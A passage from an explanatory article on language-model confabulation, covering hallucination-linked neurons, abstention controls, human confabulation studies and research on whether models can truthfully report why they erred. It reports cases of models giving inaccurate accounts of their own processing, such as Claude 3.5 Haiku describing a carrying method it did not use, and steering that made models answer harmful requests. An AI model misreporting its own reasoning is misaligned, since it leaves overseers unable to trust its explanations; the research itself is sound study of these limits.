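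Vaddi and Vaddi also scaled the neurons' activity in three of the models, on 200 new questions from each test. Zeroing the neurons raised the error rate by 0.19 percentage points on the test used to identify them, which was not statistically significant, and tripling their activity had no reliable effect either. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that H-neurons indicate hallucination but can't be used to control it. Their results are evidence against the neurons having a large causal role in the errors they measured, but don't contradict the results on over-compliance, because a model that has to choose from a list has little opportunity to become less compliant by admitting that it doesn't know.

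### Close substitutes

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, stayed closer to the original tests, using two versions of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and three sets of factual questions. Hallucination was still predictable. In the general version, Gemma 3 4B, the AUROC was 0.811 on trivia, 0.974 on biomedical questions and 0.628 on questions that people had typed into a search engine. A classifier trained on trivia scored 0.868 on the biomedical questions. So a change of subject alone didn't prevent transfer, which makes it more likely that the change of task contributed to Vaddi and Vaddi's poor results.

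The identity of the neurons was much less stable. Cavus and colleagues selected 22 neurons across the three sets of questions in Gemma 3 4B. For 19 of them, at least one neuron that the classifier had not selected had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with the selected one. The method itself makes such a choice partly arbitrary. Suppose two neurons always make the same contribution, and the classifier needs a total weight of 1 between them. Its penalty is the sum of the absolute weights:

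| Weights on the two neurons | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ½ and ½ | 1 | ½ |

When two neurons carry nearly the same information, the absolute penalty is the same whether the classifier puts all the weight on one or splits it between them, so chance features of the training data can determine which one it keeps. A squared penalty is lower when the weight is split. When Cavus and colleagues switched to a squared penalty and took the same number of top-ranked neurons, at most a quarter of the original H-neurons were among them.

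They also repeated the selection on resampled versions of the training data. The average overlap between two selections, measured with the formula Hanna and colleagues used for circuits, was 0.47 for trivia, 0.69 for biomedical questions and 0.45 for search questions. No neuron appeared in the sets for all three kinds of question. The selection is not entirely arbitrary, however, because one neuron in layer 16 was selected both for trivia in Gemma 3 4B and for biomedical questions in the medical version of the model.

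These results make it hard to attribute false answers to the selected neurons in particular. They also make an ablation harder to interpret. If zeroing nine neurons does little, correlated neurons may still be producing the same effect. But two neurons can be active at the same times and still write different vectors to the residual stream, so a close correlate is only a possible substitute. An experimenter could test for substitution by ablating the whole correlated group.

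### More errors or more abstention?

When Cavus and colleagues silenced the nine trivia neurons in Gemma 3 4B, accuracy on 500 questions fell from 0.496 to 0.472. They treat this as support for a causal role because a paired test gave p < 0.001, but that test compared the silenced model with the unaltered one. Silencing random neurons in the same layers lowered accuracy to 0.482, so only about 1 of the 2.4 percentage points, or five questions in 500, is specific to the H-neurons. Doubling the H-neurons' activity also lowered accuracy slightly, to 0.490. If H-neurons simply pushed the model towards false answers, we might have expected suppression to raise accuracy or leave it unchanged.

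However, the scoring counted every refusal as a wrong answer. The fall of 2.4 points is equivalent to 12 questions, and it could have come about in very different ways:

| What might have changed | Right | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 248 | 202 | 50 |
| More false answers | 236 | 214 | 50 |
| More abstention | 236 | 164 | 100 |

Only the figures for right answers come from the experiment; the split between false answers and refusals is invented. In the last row, the model gives 12 fewer right answers and 38 fewer false ones. This is roughly what the over-compliance account predicts, since a model that guesses less also makes fewer lucky guesses.

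The same scoring rule may have affected which neurons the search found. Cavus and colleagues labelled a question "hallucinated" if none of the ten responses was correct, so a question the model declined all ten times would count. Some of their neurons might therefore predict abstention. Gao and colleagues avoided this by leaving refusals out. Cavus and colleagues also note that they did not check whether suppression damaged the model's general abilities.

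### Recognising a name

A related line of research looks directly at how a model decides whether to answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied directions in activation space instead of single neurons. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activation vector x as a sum of a few directions d_j from a large collection:

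x ≈ b + Σ a_j · d_j

Here a_j is the activation of direction j, which is usually zero, and b is a constant. They gave two versions of Google's Gemma 2 the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Across all four kinds of name, one direction was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones.

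They then added these directions to the activity of the chat version of the smaller model. Adding the unknown-name direction made the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. When they stopped every component from writing in that direction, refusals became much rarer. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. The interventions were also very strong, since the added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream it was added to.

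These directions also affect how the model retrieves facts. Some attention heads retrieve facts from the position of a name and carry them to the end of the question. Adding the unknown-name direction made these heads attend less to the name, even for known names. Changing this direction therefore changes what the model can retrieve as well as how readily it answers.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, seems to decline questions by default. Directions that promote declining are active on any question in chat format, and directions for familiar names suppress them. For example, the model normally declines to say which sport Michael Batkin plays, because the name is unfamiliar. When experimenters activated the directions for known answers, it named a sport apparently at random.

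This could also explain false answers that occur without intervention. When a user asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave the title of a famous paper by other people. The directions for familiar names were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. The name was apparently familiar enough to trigger an answer, although Haiku lacked information about which papers Karpathy had written. The account is incomplete, since activating the directions for unfamiliar names was not enough to make Haiku decline a question about Michael Jordan. But it describes a mechanism for factual confabulation in which the error lies in the decision to answer, one of the four types of failure set out earlier.

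### One control for different kinds of question

Models also answer or decline for reasons other than names. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for something common to three kinds of unanswerable question: questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, maths problems with no solution, and questions with a false premise. For each kind, they subtracted a model's average activity on answerable questions from its average on unanswerable ones. The cosines between the three resulting directions ranged from 0.24 to 0.57, so the directions were related but far from identical.

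Lim and colleagues then found the single direction that best summarises all three. If the three directions had the same cosine c with each other, the share that one direction could capture would be

share = (1 + 2c) / 3

or a third if they were unrelated and all of it if they were identical. The actual share was 0.55 to 0.67 in three models. Adding this direction made the models abstain on 78 to 100 percent of answerable questions of the same three kinds, compared with at most 13 percent for a random direction. It also worked on TriviaQA, which had played no part in finding it, with abstention at 88 to 93 percent. Subtracting the direction made models answer questions that they had previously declined, including harmful requests, which fits the idea of a general readiness to comply.

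More abstention did not always mean fewer false statements. Lim and colleagues counted a response as abstention if it rejected the question's premise. When they asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (it was Cleopatra), the intervention led Gemma 3 to reject the premise, calling the question a trick, and to make up the claim that neither man had children.

Other evidence points to particular components. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured ten models' preference for answering before they had written anything:

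margin = logit of the top answering token − logit of the top abstaining token

A positive margin means that the model is about to answer. On average, 27 percent of unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more. Nguyen and colleagues then searched each model for attention heads and feed-forward layers that affect the margin, and found that typically about 5 percent of these components do. Components that push the model towards answering tend to come earlier than those that push it towards abstaining, which are often too weak to reverse the decision.

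Amplifying either group by a factor of up to three mostly exchanged one error for the other:

| Components amplified | Answers to unanswerable questions | Abstentions on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Those favouring answering | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Those favouring abstaining | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Ablating the components that favour answering made models answer more often, not less. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components also help to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so removing them disrupts the decision whether to answer. An experimenter who relied on ablation alone might have concluded that these components suppress answering.

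This sequence also differs from the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a tendency to decline comes first and recognising a name removes it. In Nguyen and colleagues' models, a tendency to answer builds up first. The difference may come from the models or from the questions, many of which don't depend on recognising a name.

### Separate contents, common cause

If a shared control decides whether a model answers, false facts and faulty inferences could have a common cause even when different components produce them. Suppose a model recalls birthdays with one set of components and works out syllogisms with another. It lacks the right date for 40 percent of birthdays and fails to work out 20 percent of syllogisms. In both cases, the same control lets it answer anyway 75 percent of the time, and all those answers are wrong. The model will then give false dates for 40 × 0.75 = 30 percent of birthdays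 and wrong conclusions for 20 × 0.75 = 15 percent of syllogisms.

| Intervention | False birthdays | Wrong conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 15% |
| Control lets through 25% instead of 75% | 10% | 5% |
| Model lacks 60% of dates instead of 40% | 45% | 15% |

Recall and inference share only the control. Adjusting it removes two-thirds of both kinds of error, so someone who studied only that intervention would conclude that the errors are the same. Damaging the memory for dates increases only one kind, which would suggest that they are separate to someone who had not seen the first result.

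The example assumes that the model has some internal signal that its inference has failed. That is plausible for a maths problem with missing information, where the model lacks something it needs, as it does with an unfamiliar name. It is less plausible for an invalid syllogism with a believable conclusion, where the model may have no sign that anything is wrong. A control that responds to uncertainty would then fail to prevent the error at almost any setting.

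### The missing test on logic

None of these six papers reports how changing the H-neurons, or the control over whether a model answers, affects the conclusions the model draws from premises it is given. Gao and colleagues included maths problems in one of their four tests, but only to see whether the model would abandon a right answer under pressure. Lim and colleagues used maths problems that a model should decline to answer. Nguyen and colleagues exclude wrong answers to answerable questions, a category that includes most logical errors.

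The missing test is to select H-neurons using trivia alone, then scale their activations while the model judges valid and invalid syllogisms, counting wrong verdicts and abstentions separately. If H-neurons make a model more likely to give a definite conclusion, suppressing them should make it say "nothing follows" more often. This would correct errors on invalid syllogisms, but a model that had only become more cautious would also start rejecting valid ones.

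The test with misleading passages suggests that suppression could also make logical errors more common. Suppressing H-neurons generally made models less likely to adopt false information from the prompt, which Gao and colleagues count as an improvement. But solving a logic problem requires adopting its premises, even when they are false. If a problem states that four weeks last 40 days, a less compliant model might use 28 instead. Suppression could then reduce factual confabulation while increasing logical errors. That would look like a dissociation between the two errors, but a single mechanism that affects them in opposite ways could produce it.

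## What confabulation in people shows about self-report

Asking a model whether its wrong answer came from a false fact or a faulty inference would be easier than changing its neurons, which requires access to its inner workings. The model's reply would be a *self-report*, a system's own statement about how or why it produced an answer. Psychologists have studied self-reports in people for decades and found that people can sincerely describe events that never happened and give reasons that played no part in what they did.

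In medicine, confabulation usually takes the form of false memories, most often after brain damage that causes amnesia. The psychologist Morris Moscovitch calls it "honest lying" in his 1995 chapter *Confabulation*. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes a 61-year-old patient, C, whose memory had failed after years of heavy drinking. In the early 2000s, C gave the year as 1976. After about ten weeks in hospital, he said he had been there for two days. He said his brother was away because he had emigrated, although the brother was visiting him every week. Some of his false statements had once been true. He said he had worked as an aircraft technician the year before, but he had held that job three decades earlier.

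### Errors on a test and errors in life

Clinicians distinguish *provoked* confabulations, which appear when someone tests a patient's memory, from *spontaneous* ones, which appear without prompting. In *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996) studied 16 patients with severe amnesia to find out whether the spontaneous kind is just a more severe version of the provoked kind. They measured provoked confabulation by having patients learn a list of words and counting the wrong words each patient "recalled" (healthy people produce about one in the whole test). They classified the six patients who had ever acted on a false memory as spontaneous confabulators. Patient 1, a 58-year-old woman, walked out of a test session to watch her children playing on the terrace, although they were all adults. Patient 2 went to a doctor's office and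 asked to use the telephone to arrange that afternoon's deer hunt.

Four of the 16 patients show the pattern most clearly:

| Patient | Acted on false memories | Wrong words recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 65 |
| 14 | No | 1 |
| 16 | No | 37 |

The patients who acted on false memories did not recall reliably more wrong words than the other patients, as they should have if spontaneous confabulation were the severe form of a single disorder. Two spontaneous confabulators recalled a number of wrong words within the normal range, while three patients who never acted on a false memory recalled 19, 20 and 37. Schnider and colleagues call this a double dissociation and conclude that the two kinds of confabulation are different disorders.

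This is Teuber's argument applied to errors. Patients 1 and 16 form a crossover, because each is worse than the other on one of the measures, so no single scale of severity can explain both. Patients 14 and 4 rule out a variable that increases one kind of error and reduces the other, because both kinds increase from patient 14 to patient 4. From patient 1 to patient 16, one kind increases while the other disappears, so the four patients, taken at face value, show a reversed association.

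But both measures reflect more than a tendency to confabulate. Patient 1 could not recall a single word after a delay, and was usually astonished at the idea that she had learned a list. Someone who offers few words has few chances to offer a wrong one, just as a model that declines most questions makes few false statements. Among the 16 patients, those who recalled more correct words after the delay also produced more wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.76. Schnider and colleagues suggest that provoked confabulations are a side effect of searching a poor memory more widely. The two kinds of confabulation could therefore share a faulty process and still dissociate, because willingness to answer affects only the count of wrong words.

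People also need the opportunity to act on a false memory. When asked, patient 9 invented unrealistic plans for her day. She never tried to carry them out, but she was paralysed on her left side, which may have limited her opportunity to do so.

A follow-up study of 29 amnesic patients, *Forms of confabulation* (Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues, 2012), distinguished four forms: wrong words on a memory test, false answers to questions, false memories that patients act on, and fantastic stories. The wrong words again dissociated from the other three forms, but false answers to questions were about twice as common in patients who acted on false memories as in the others (10 against 5 on average).

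The claim that these two forms also doubly dissociate depends on three patients. One acted on false memories but gave only one false answer, while two others gave 7 and 21 false answers and apparently did not act on them. The patient who gave 21 said that he was a spy and that armed soldiers had landed in his garden by helicopter. He also occasionally tried to leave the unit without explaining why, so he may well have been acting on his stories. If he was, he is not evidence for a dissociation.

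Evidence from recovery is also ambiguous. Kopelman notes that spontaneous confabulation usually fades within nine months to three years, leaving only provoked errors. The provoked errors could be a milder form of the same disorder, or a separate disorder that lasts longer. Dalla Barba and Kopelman (2017), in *Confabulations and related disorders*, leave open whether the forms are distinct or lie along one dimension. They complain that researchers compare patients who confabulate once or twice with patients who do it constantly, which makes any conclusion about mechanisms doubtful.

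### Retrieval, monitoring and time

An old explanation of confabulation is that patients invent things to fill gaps in their memory. To test this, Schnider and colleagues asked 15 questions about people, places and things that don't exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?". These resemble the questions about made-up medicines in the research on H-neurons. Healthy people answered 0.8 of them on average, spontaneous confabulators 3.2 and the other patients 1.1. The differences were not significant, but only five spontaneous confabulators took the test, so it could easily have missed a real difference. In the larger follow-up, patients who answered more such questions also tended to give more false answers on a separate questionnaire (a correlation of 0.69). *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* concludes that gap-filling explains some false answers to questions but not the false memories that patients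 act on.

Confusion about time explains those better. Schnider and colleagues showed patients a series of pictures and asked whether each had already appeared in that series. An hour later they repeated the task with the same pictures in different roles, and told patients to count only repeats within the new series. They then calculated

confusion = FP₂/H₂ − FP₁/H₁

where H is the number of repeats a patient correctly recognised in each series and FP is the number of pictures the patient wrongly called repeats. A patient with 30 correct responses both times, but 3 false ones in the first series and 18 in the second, would score 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Every spontaneous confabulator who took the test scored higher than every other patient. The number of wrong words on the memory test had no significant relation to this score.

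On this account, patient 1 had real memories of small children and could not tell that those memories no longer applied. Nahum and colleagues call the missing ability *reality filtering* and also tested it with a guessing game. Patients saw two faces and predicted which one would have a black disk on its nose. When the disk did not appear on the usual face, they were supposed to switch to the other. Patients who acted on false memories failed to switch 74 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the other patients.

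Other researchers explain confabulation differently. Moscovitch and Asaf Gilboa argue that patients retrieve the wrong memory because their memory search is damaged, then fail to reject it because their ability to check memories is damaged too. In their studies, confabulating patients also made mistakes when retelling fairy tales and Bible stories, which confusion about when something happened does not obviously explain. Marcia Johnson proposed that patients can't tell memories of real events from memories of imagined ones. Gianfranco Dalla Barba thinks that they mistake habits and routines for particular events, a view close to the reality-filtering account.

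These theories may partly describe different errors. Nahum and colleagues found that slowness on a test of switching between letters and numbers best predicted false answers to questions, while the guessing game best identified patients who acted on false memories. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* reports that confabulation can follow damage to more than 20 brain areas, so a single cause seems unlikely.

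All of these theories place the fault in memory or in how it is checked. Patient 1 arguably gave the correct explanation for leaving the test session, since she left because she falsely believed that her children were on the terrace. To find out whether people can also be wrong about their own reasons, an experimenter needs to know the real cause of an action without asking them.

### Wrong reasons without amnesia

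Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Each half then mainly receives what appears on the opposite side of the patient's view, and usually only the left half can speak. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux briefly showed one such patient, PS, a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, then asked PS to point to related pictures. PS pointed to a chicken with the right hand and a shovel with the left. The shovel went with the snow, but PS explained that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

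The half of the brain that spoke had presumably not seen the snow. It could see which picture the left hand had chosen, and the chicken shed was a plausible reason for that choice. Gazzaniga attributes such explanations to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere that makes sense of whatever the person does. Paolo Bartolomeo and colleagues have proposed something similar for patients with right-hemisphere damage who deny that their paralysed left arm belongs to them.

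Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that healthy people also often infer their reasons. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but about 40 percent chose the one on the far right and only 12 percent the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind such judgements and instead pick a cause that seems plausible, much as an onlooker would.

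In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to detect when an individual gives false reasons. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

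People noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 trials (13 percent). Even with unlimited time and two quite different faces, they noticed no more than 27 percent of the swaps at once. The overall figure was at most 26 percent, including people who said only afterwards that they had noticed something. Some people may have stayed silent out of politeness, but Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that later interviews ruled out a fear of mentioning the swap.

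Most people explained a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen the blonde woman. Raters who did not know which photographs had been switched found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between explanations of real and swapped choices. However, the explanations averaged fewer than 40 characters, so there was little room for a difference to show.

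It is not clear that all of this should be called "confabulation". Kopelman wants to reserve the word for unintended false memories in neurological amnesia, because a broader meaning could group together phenomena with different causes. Max Coltheart, by contrast, sees confabulation as part of a general human drive to understand causes. This resembles the dispute over the word "hallucination" in language models. The people in the photograph experiment had no known brain damage, so the experiment gives no reason to think they made the same kind of error as patient 1.

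### What follows from a false explanation

In each of these studies, the experimenter arranged a cause or an outcome and then compared it with the person's explanation. PS gave a fluent answer that left out the snow, and people who had chosen a blonde woman confidently praised dark hair when explaining their choice. A system can therefore give a sincere, fluent explanation without having access to the real cause at the time. If false explanations sound like true ones, listeners can't use confidence or detail to tell them apart, but this doesn't show that most explanations are false. It therefore doesn't establish the "radical reading" that Johansson and colleagues mention, on which confabulation is the norm and truthful reporting needs special proof.

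The split-brain case depends on the speaking hemisphere having no information about the snow, and cutting the corpus callosum does not guarantee that. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported two split-brain patients who could respond to objects on either side of their visual field, whether they answered aloud or with either hand. The patients could not compare objects on opposite sides, so their perception was still divided in some respects. PS's explanation suggests that information about the snow had not reached his speaking hemisphere, but with another patient an experimenter would need to check this before calling the explanation a confabulation.

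If position had no effect on which stockings people chose, about 25 percent should have chosen each pair. About 40 percent chose the pair on the far right, an excess of 15 percentage points, so most of them might have chosen it anyway. Their denials that position influenced them could have been true. Nobody can tell which individuals were wrong about position, but anyone who claimed to have found a better knit was mistaken, because the pairs were identical. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson expected people to notice influences that the experiments' design had hidden from them. Someone who sees the stockings in only one arrangement can't compare it with another, as an experimenter can.

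Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) write in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, but that nobody had built a continuing programme of experiments on it. They offer their photograph experiments as a remedy because these identify particular false explanations, not just a pattern across a group.

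Those experiments don't rule out that people know their reasons when they choose a face, forget them within seconds and then find new ones in the photograph they are holding. The failure would then be one of memory, and they might have answered correctly if asked sooner. Some explanations did preserve the original reason. One person, shown the rejected photograph of a solemn-looking woman, said, "I chose her because she smiled". That reason could only have come from the original choice.

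### When people report accurately

Timing matters in other tasks too. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to if they think aloud while working. Someone multiplying 17 by 6 can say "60, then 42, so 102" as the numbers come to mind. If asked afterwards why they split 17 into 10 and 7, they may have to guess, because they never attended to the reason. On this view, how reliable a report is depends on whether the information it requires was available at the time, so general claims that people do or don't know their own minds are too broad.

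Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people often name the right cause, but argued that this happens mostly when the cause is obvious and plausible enough to infer from a general theory of human behaviour. A person who says "I jumped because of the bang" may be observing their own mind, or may be inferring the cause as any bystander would.

An experimenter can separate these possibilities by comparing people's explanations with onlookers' guesses. Suppose people correctly identify the cause of 70 of 100 choices. If onlookers with the same outside information also identify 70, the accuracy is no evidence of special access. If the onlookers identify only 40, the people making the choices are probably using information that the onlookers lack, though it could come from memories of earlier choices rather than direct access to the process. Accuracy alone can't distinguish self-knowledge from a good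 theory of how people choose, and tests of self-report in language models have the same problem.

### Self-report as a separate performance

PS did well at choosing the shovel and badly at explaining the choice, so the explanation must have required something that the choice did not. By itself this is a single dissociation, so Teuber's objection applies. Explaining a choice might just be harder than making one, even if both draw on the same resource.

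The opposite pattern also occurs. Nine of Schnider and colleagues' patients had severely impaired recall but answered none of the questions about invented people, places and things, correctly recognising that they did not know. Two of the nine were spontaneous confabulators, including the man who wanted to arrange a deer hunt. He recognised the limits of his general knowledge but was wrong about his own plans for the afternoon, so even self-report may not be a single ability.

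These cases don't establish a clean double dissociation between doing a task and reporting on it, because PS had to identify a cause, whereas the amnesic patients only had to recognise that they had no answer. A better comparison would score both the answer and the explanation for the same questions, in the same people, under at least two kinds of damage or interference. A crossover would show that answering and explaining don't depend on a single resource, though they could still share many parts, as the tasks in Chater's examples do.

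If explaining an answer uses even some processes that producing it doesn't, someone can become better at explaining errors without making fewer of them, or stop making an error while still describing its cause wrongly. A plausible self-report is evidence about the mechanism behind an answer only to the extent that similar reports have matched causes the experimenter already knew.

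## Whether a model can say which kind of error it made

Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, saying it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the researchers had also traced how the model produced the answer and found that it had not carried anything.

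The model had worked along two parallel paths. One estimated that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 comes to about 92. The other used only the last digits and a memorised table, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together, "about 92" and "ends in 5" give 95. The entry for 6 and 9 also helps the model predict years in journal citations. When the researchers replaced it with the entry for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which confirmed the table's role.

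A model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to add through whatever weight changes produce correct answers. Its explanation therefore need not match its method. If Haiku had answered 85 and explained, "I forgot to carry the 1," that would have sounded like an honest diagnosis of a reasoning error but been false.

### When "I misremembered" is evidence

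A model that says "I misremembered" after a wrong answer is making a claim about what caused the error. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for counting a model's description of its internal state as introspection. The description must be accurate, and it must be *grounded*, meaning that it would have been different if the state had been different. The state must influence the description inside the model, not through text the model has already written and can reread. Finally, the model must represent the state as its own before describing it, a condition that Lindsey's experiments test only indirectly.

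Accuracy alone can mislead. If nine in ten errors in a test set are factual confabulations, a model that always replies "I misremembered" will be right 90 percent of the time. An experimenter can expose this by disturbing the model's recall in some runs and its inference in others, and then calculating

G = P(blames memory | recall disturbed) − P(blames memory | inference disturbed)

for the wrong answers. A perfectly grounded report gives G = 1. The model that always blames its memory gives G = 0, however accurate it is.

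When a model writes out its working, a correct account of its error may come only from rereading the text. The model that turned "4 weeks" into "40 days" could find and correctly describe its mistake that way, as could any other reader. *Programming with Data* (2026) deliberately uses this outside view. Its diagnostic prompt gives a model a question, the right answer and a wrong answer, and asks whether the error came from a gap in knowledge or from weak reasoning. The judging model has only this text to go on, and a chatbot that explains its own mistake may also be relying only on the text.

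Some errors have no underlying reason that the model could report. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a game in which a user tells a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and reply only "DONE". Suppose the model picks tokens deterministically until the user asks for the number, then samples at random. Different runs may give 3, 7 or 9. Because the model was in the same state in every run until the user asked, it cannot have chosen a different number in each run beforehand.

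DeepSeek-V3's three dates for Kalai's birthday may be a similar case. If the model gave 3 July one time and 15 June another only because of random sampling, any reason it offered for preferring one would be invented. But something must have made it give a date instead of abstaining, so it is better to ask the model why it answered than why it chose that date.

### Three ways for a report to fail

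The simplest failure is *no access*, where the state that caused the error has no influence on what the model writes about it. The addition case looks like an example, but the researchers traced how the model computed the sum, not how it produced the explanation. Information about the two paths may have been available when the model described the school method. If so, the case would be *misreporting*, where information about the cause reaches the components that produce the report but the model reports something else. A report can also be right without any access if it is an *educated guess*. For example, "I probably misremembered" is a good guess about any model that gets an obscure birthday wrong.

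An experimenter can test whether a model is only making educated guesses about its errors by giving the same questions and answers to another model, or to a simple classifier that sees only the input. If either one diagnoses the errors equally well, the first model's accuracy is not evidence that it has access to its own internal processes.

It is harder to tell whether a model is misreporting information or lacks access to it, because finding the information somewhere inside the model does not show that the model has access to it. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model nine short sentences, added a vector to its activations on one of them, and asked which sentence they had altered. Early in pretraining, a probe identified the sentence 98.3 percent of the time, while the model answered correctly 11.1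 percent of the time, which is chance. In the released base model, the probe was right 99.1 percent of the time and the model 89.6 percent.

The information was therefore present long before the model reported it. But the probe also scored 37.2 percent on the untrained network, which had not yet learned to report anything. A failed report doesn't prove that a model generally lacks access either. When Rubin and colleagues added the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the finished model's accuracy fell from 89.6 to 37.7 percent. To show misreporting, an experimenter would have to leave the cause unchanged, change only the components that produce the report, and get the right report.

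*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) argues that models contain information about their errors that they can't use when assessing themselves. It cites evidence that internal representations of confidence drive decisions to abstain. The confidence models state in words, however, doesn't guide those decisions, even when penalties for errors make abstaining the best choice. A statement such as "I'm 90 percent sure" may therefore not describe the process that determines whether a model answers.

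### Predicting one's own behaviour

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. These models did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour, so they passed the outsider test, though only on simple tasks.

Siyuan Song and colleagues object that models are better at predicting models similar to them, and a model is most similar to itself. In their 2025 study, which used judgements about language, similarity largely explained the advantage that models had in predicting themselves. Binder used a different task, so this result weakens his conclusion but doesn't refute it. It does show that the outside model used for comparison should be as similar to the tested model as possible.

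Even a real advantage might not come from monitoring. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that a model could simulate its own behaviour by processing the hypothetical question as usual and reading off the answer. It could learn this way that it would give 3 July as Kalai's birthday, but not whether the error came from recall or inference.

In 2025, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using randomly generated weights for the attributes of each option. The models could then report the weights without seeing their own choices, and further training improved their reports. Random weights can't be guessed from common sense, so this is good evidence that a model can report something it has learned about itself. But the model may have stored "I care a lot about price" as a general fact, which would not reveal what decided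 a particular choice, and someone who asks why an answer was wrong wants to know what produced that answer.

### Noticing an injected concept

Lindsey tested whether a model has access to its momentary states by steering it with a vector for a word such as "dust" while asking whether it detected an injected thought. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, noticed the injection and identified the concept about 20 percent of the time. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so it could not infer the concept from its own text. The model never reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

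Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model can explain an error. The model read a sentence and had to reply with the word that came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually called it an accident. It more often claimed the word as intentional if Lindsey had added the vector for "bread" to its activations on the earlier sentence. Adding the vector after the forced reply had no similar effect. The model therefore seems to use its earlier activations when it answers, and diagnosing an error would require that kind of access. But the added vector also led the model to make up an explanation for why bread had come to mind.

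Other researchers have reproduced the basic result. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found moderate detection rates and no false positives across varied prompts. Researchers mainly dispute what the models detect. Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported injections in these trials. When the researchers offered separate options for altered text and altered activations, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported no intervention.

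These models may detect only that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues could not test the version of Claude that Lindsey used, so they have not shown that this explains Claude's success, but Lindsey's design does not rule out that explanation.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports that large open models can detect that a concept has been injected but can't reliably identify it, and that they tend to make up common, concrete concepts such as "apple". A model with the same limitation might correctly detect that an answer was wrong but make up the cause.

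Yes-or-no questions add another difficulty. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that an injection can make a model more likely to answer "yes" to anything. Lindsey checked for this with unrelated questions and found no such shift in Opus 4.1. Rubin and colleagues avoided the problem by asking which sentence an experimenter had altered.

### Memory or the prompt?

In a 2026 study, Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues asked models something close to whether an answer came from memory. They gave models evidence against a stored fact, such as a claim that the capital of France is Rome. They then measured how strongly the model internally represented the stored answer and the contradicting one, and sorted each strength into one of three levels. After seeing 30 labelled examples, the model had to predict the level for new cases.

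Singh and colleagues then trained simple classifiers that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", in the form in which they enter the model. The classifiers saw neither the rest of the prompt nor anything the model computed from it. The table shows the percentage of levels that each predicted correctly:

| Level to predict | Model itself | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B: stored answer | 46 | 50 |
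| Llama 3 70B: contradicting answer | 54 | 55 |
| Gemma 3 27B: stored answer | 48 | 57 |
| Gemma 3 27B: contradicting answer | 42 | 50 |

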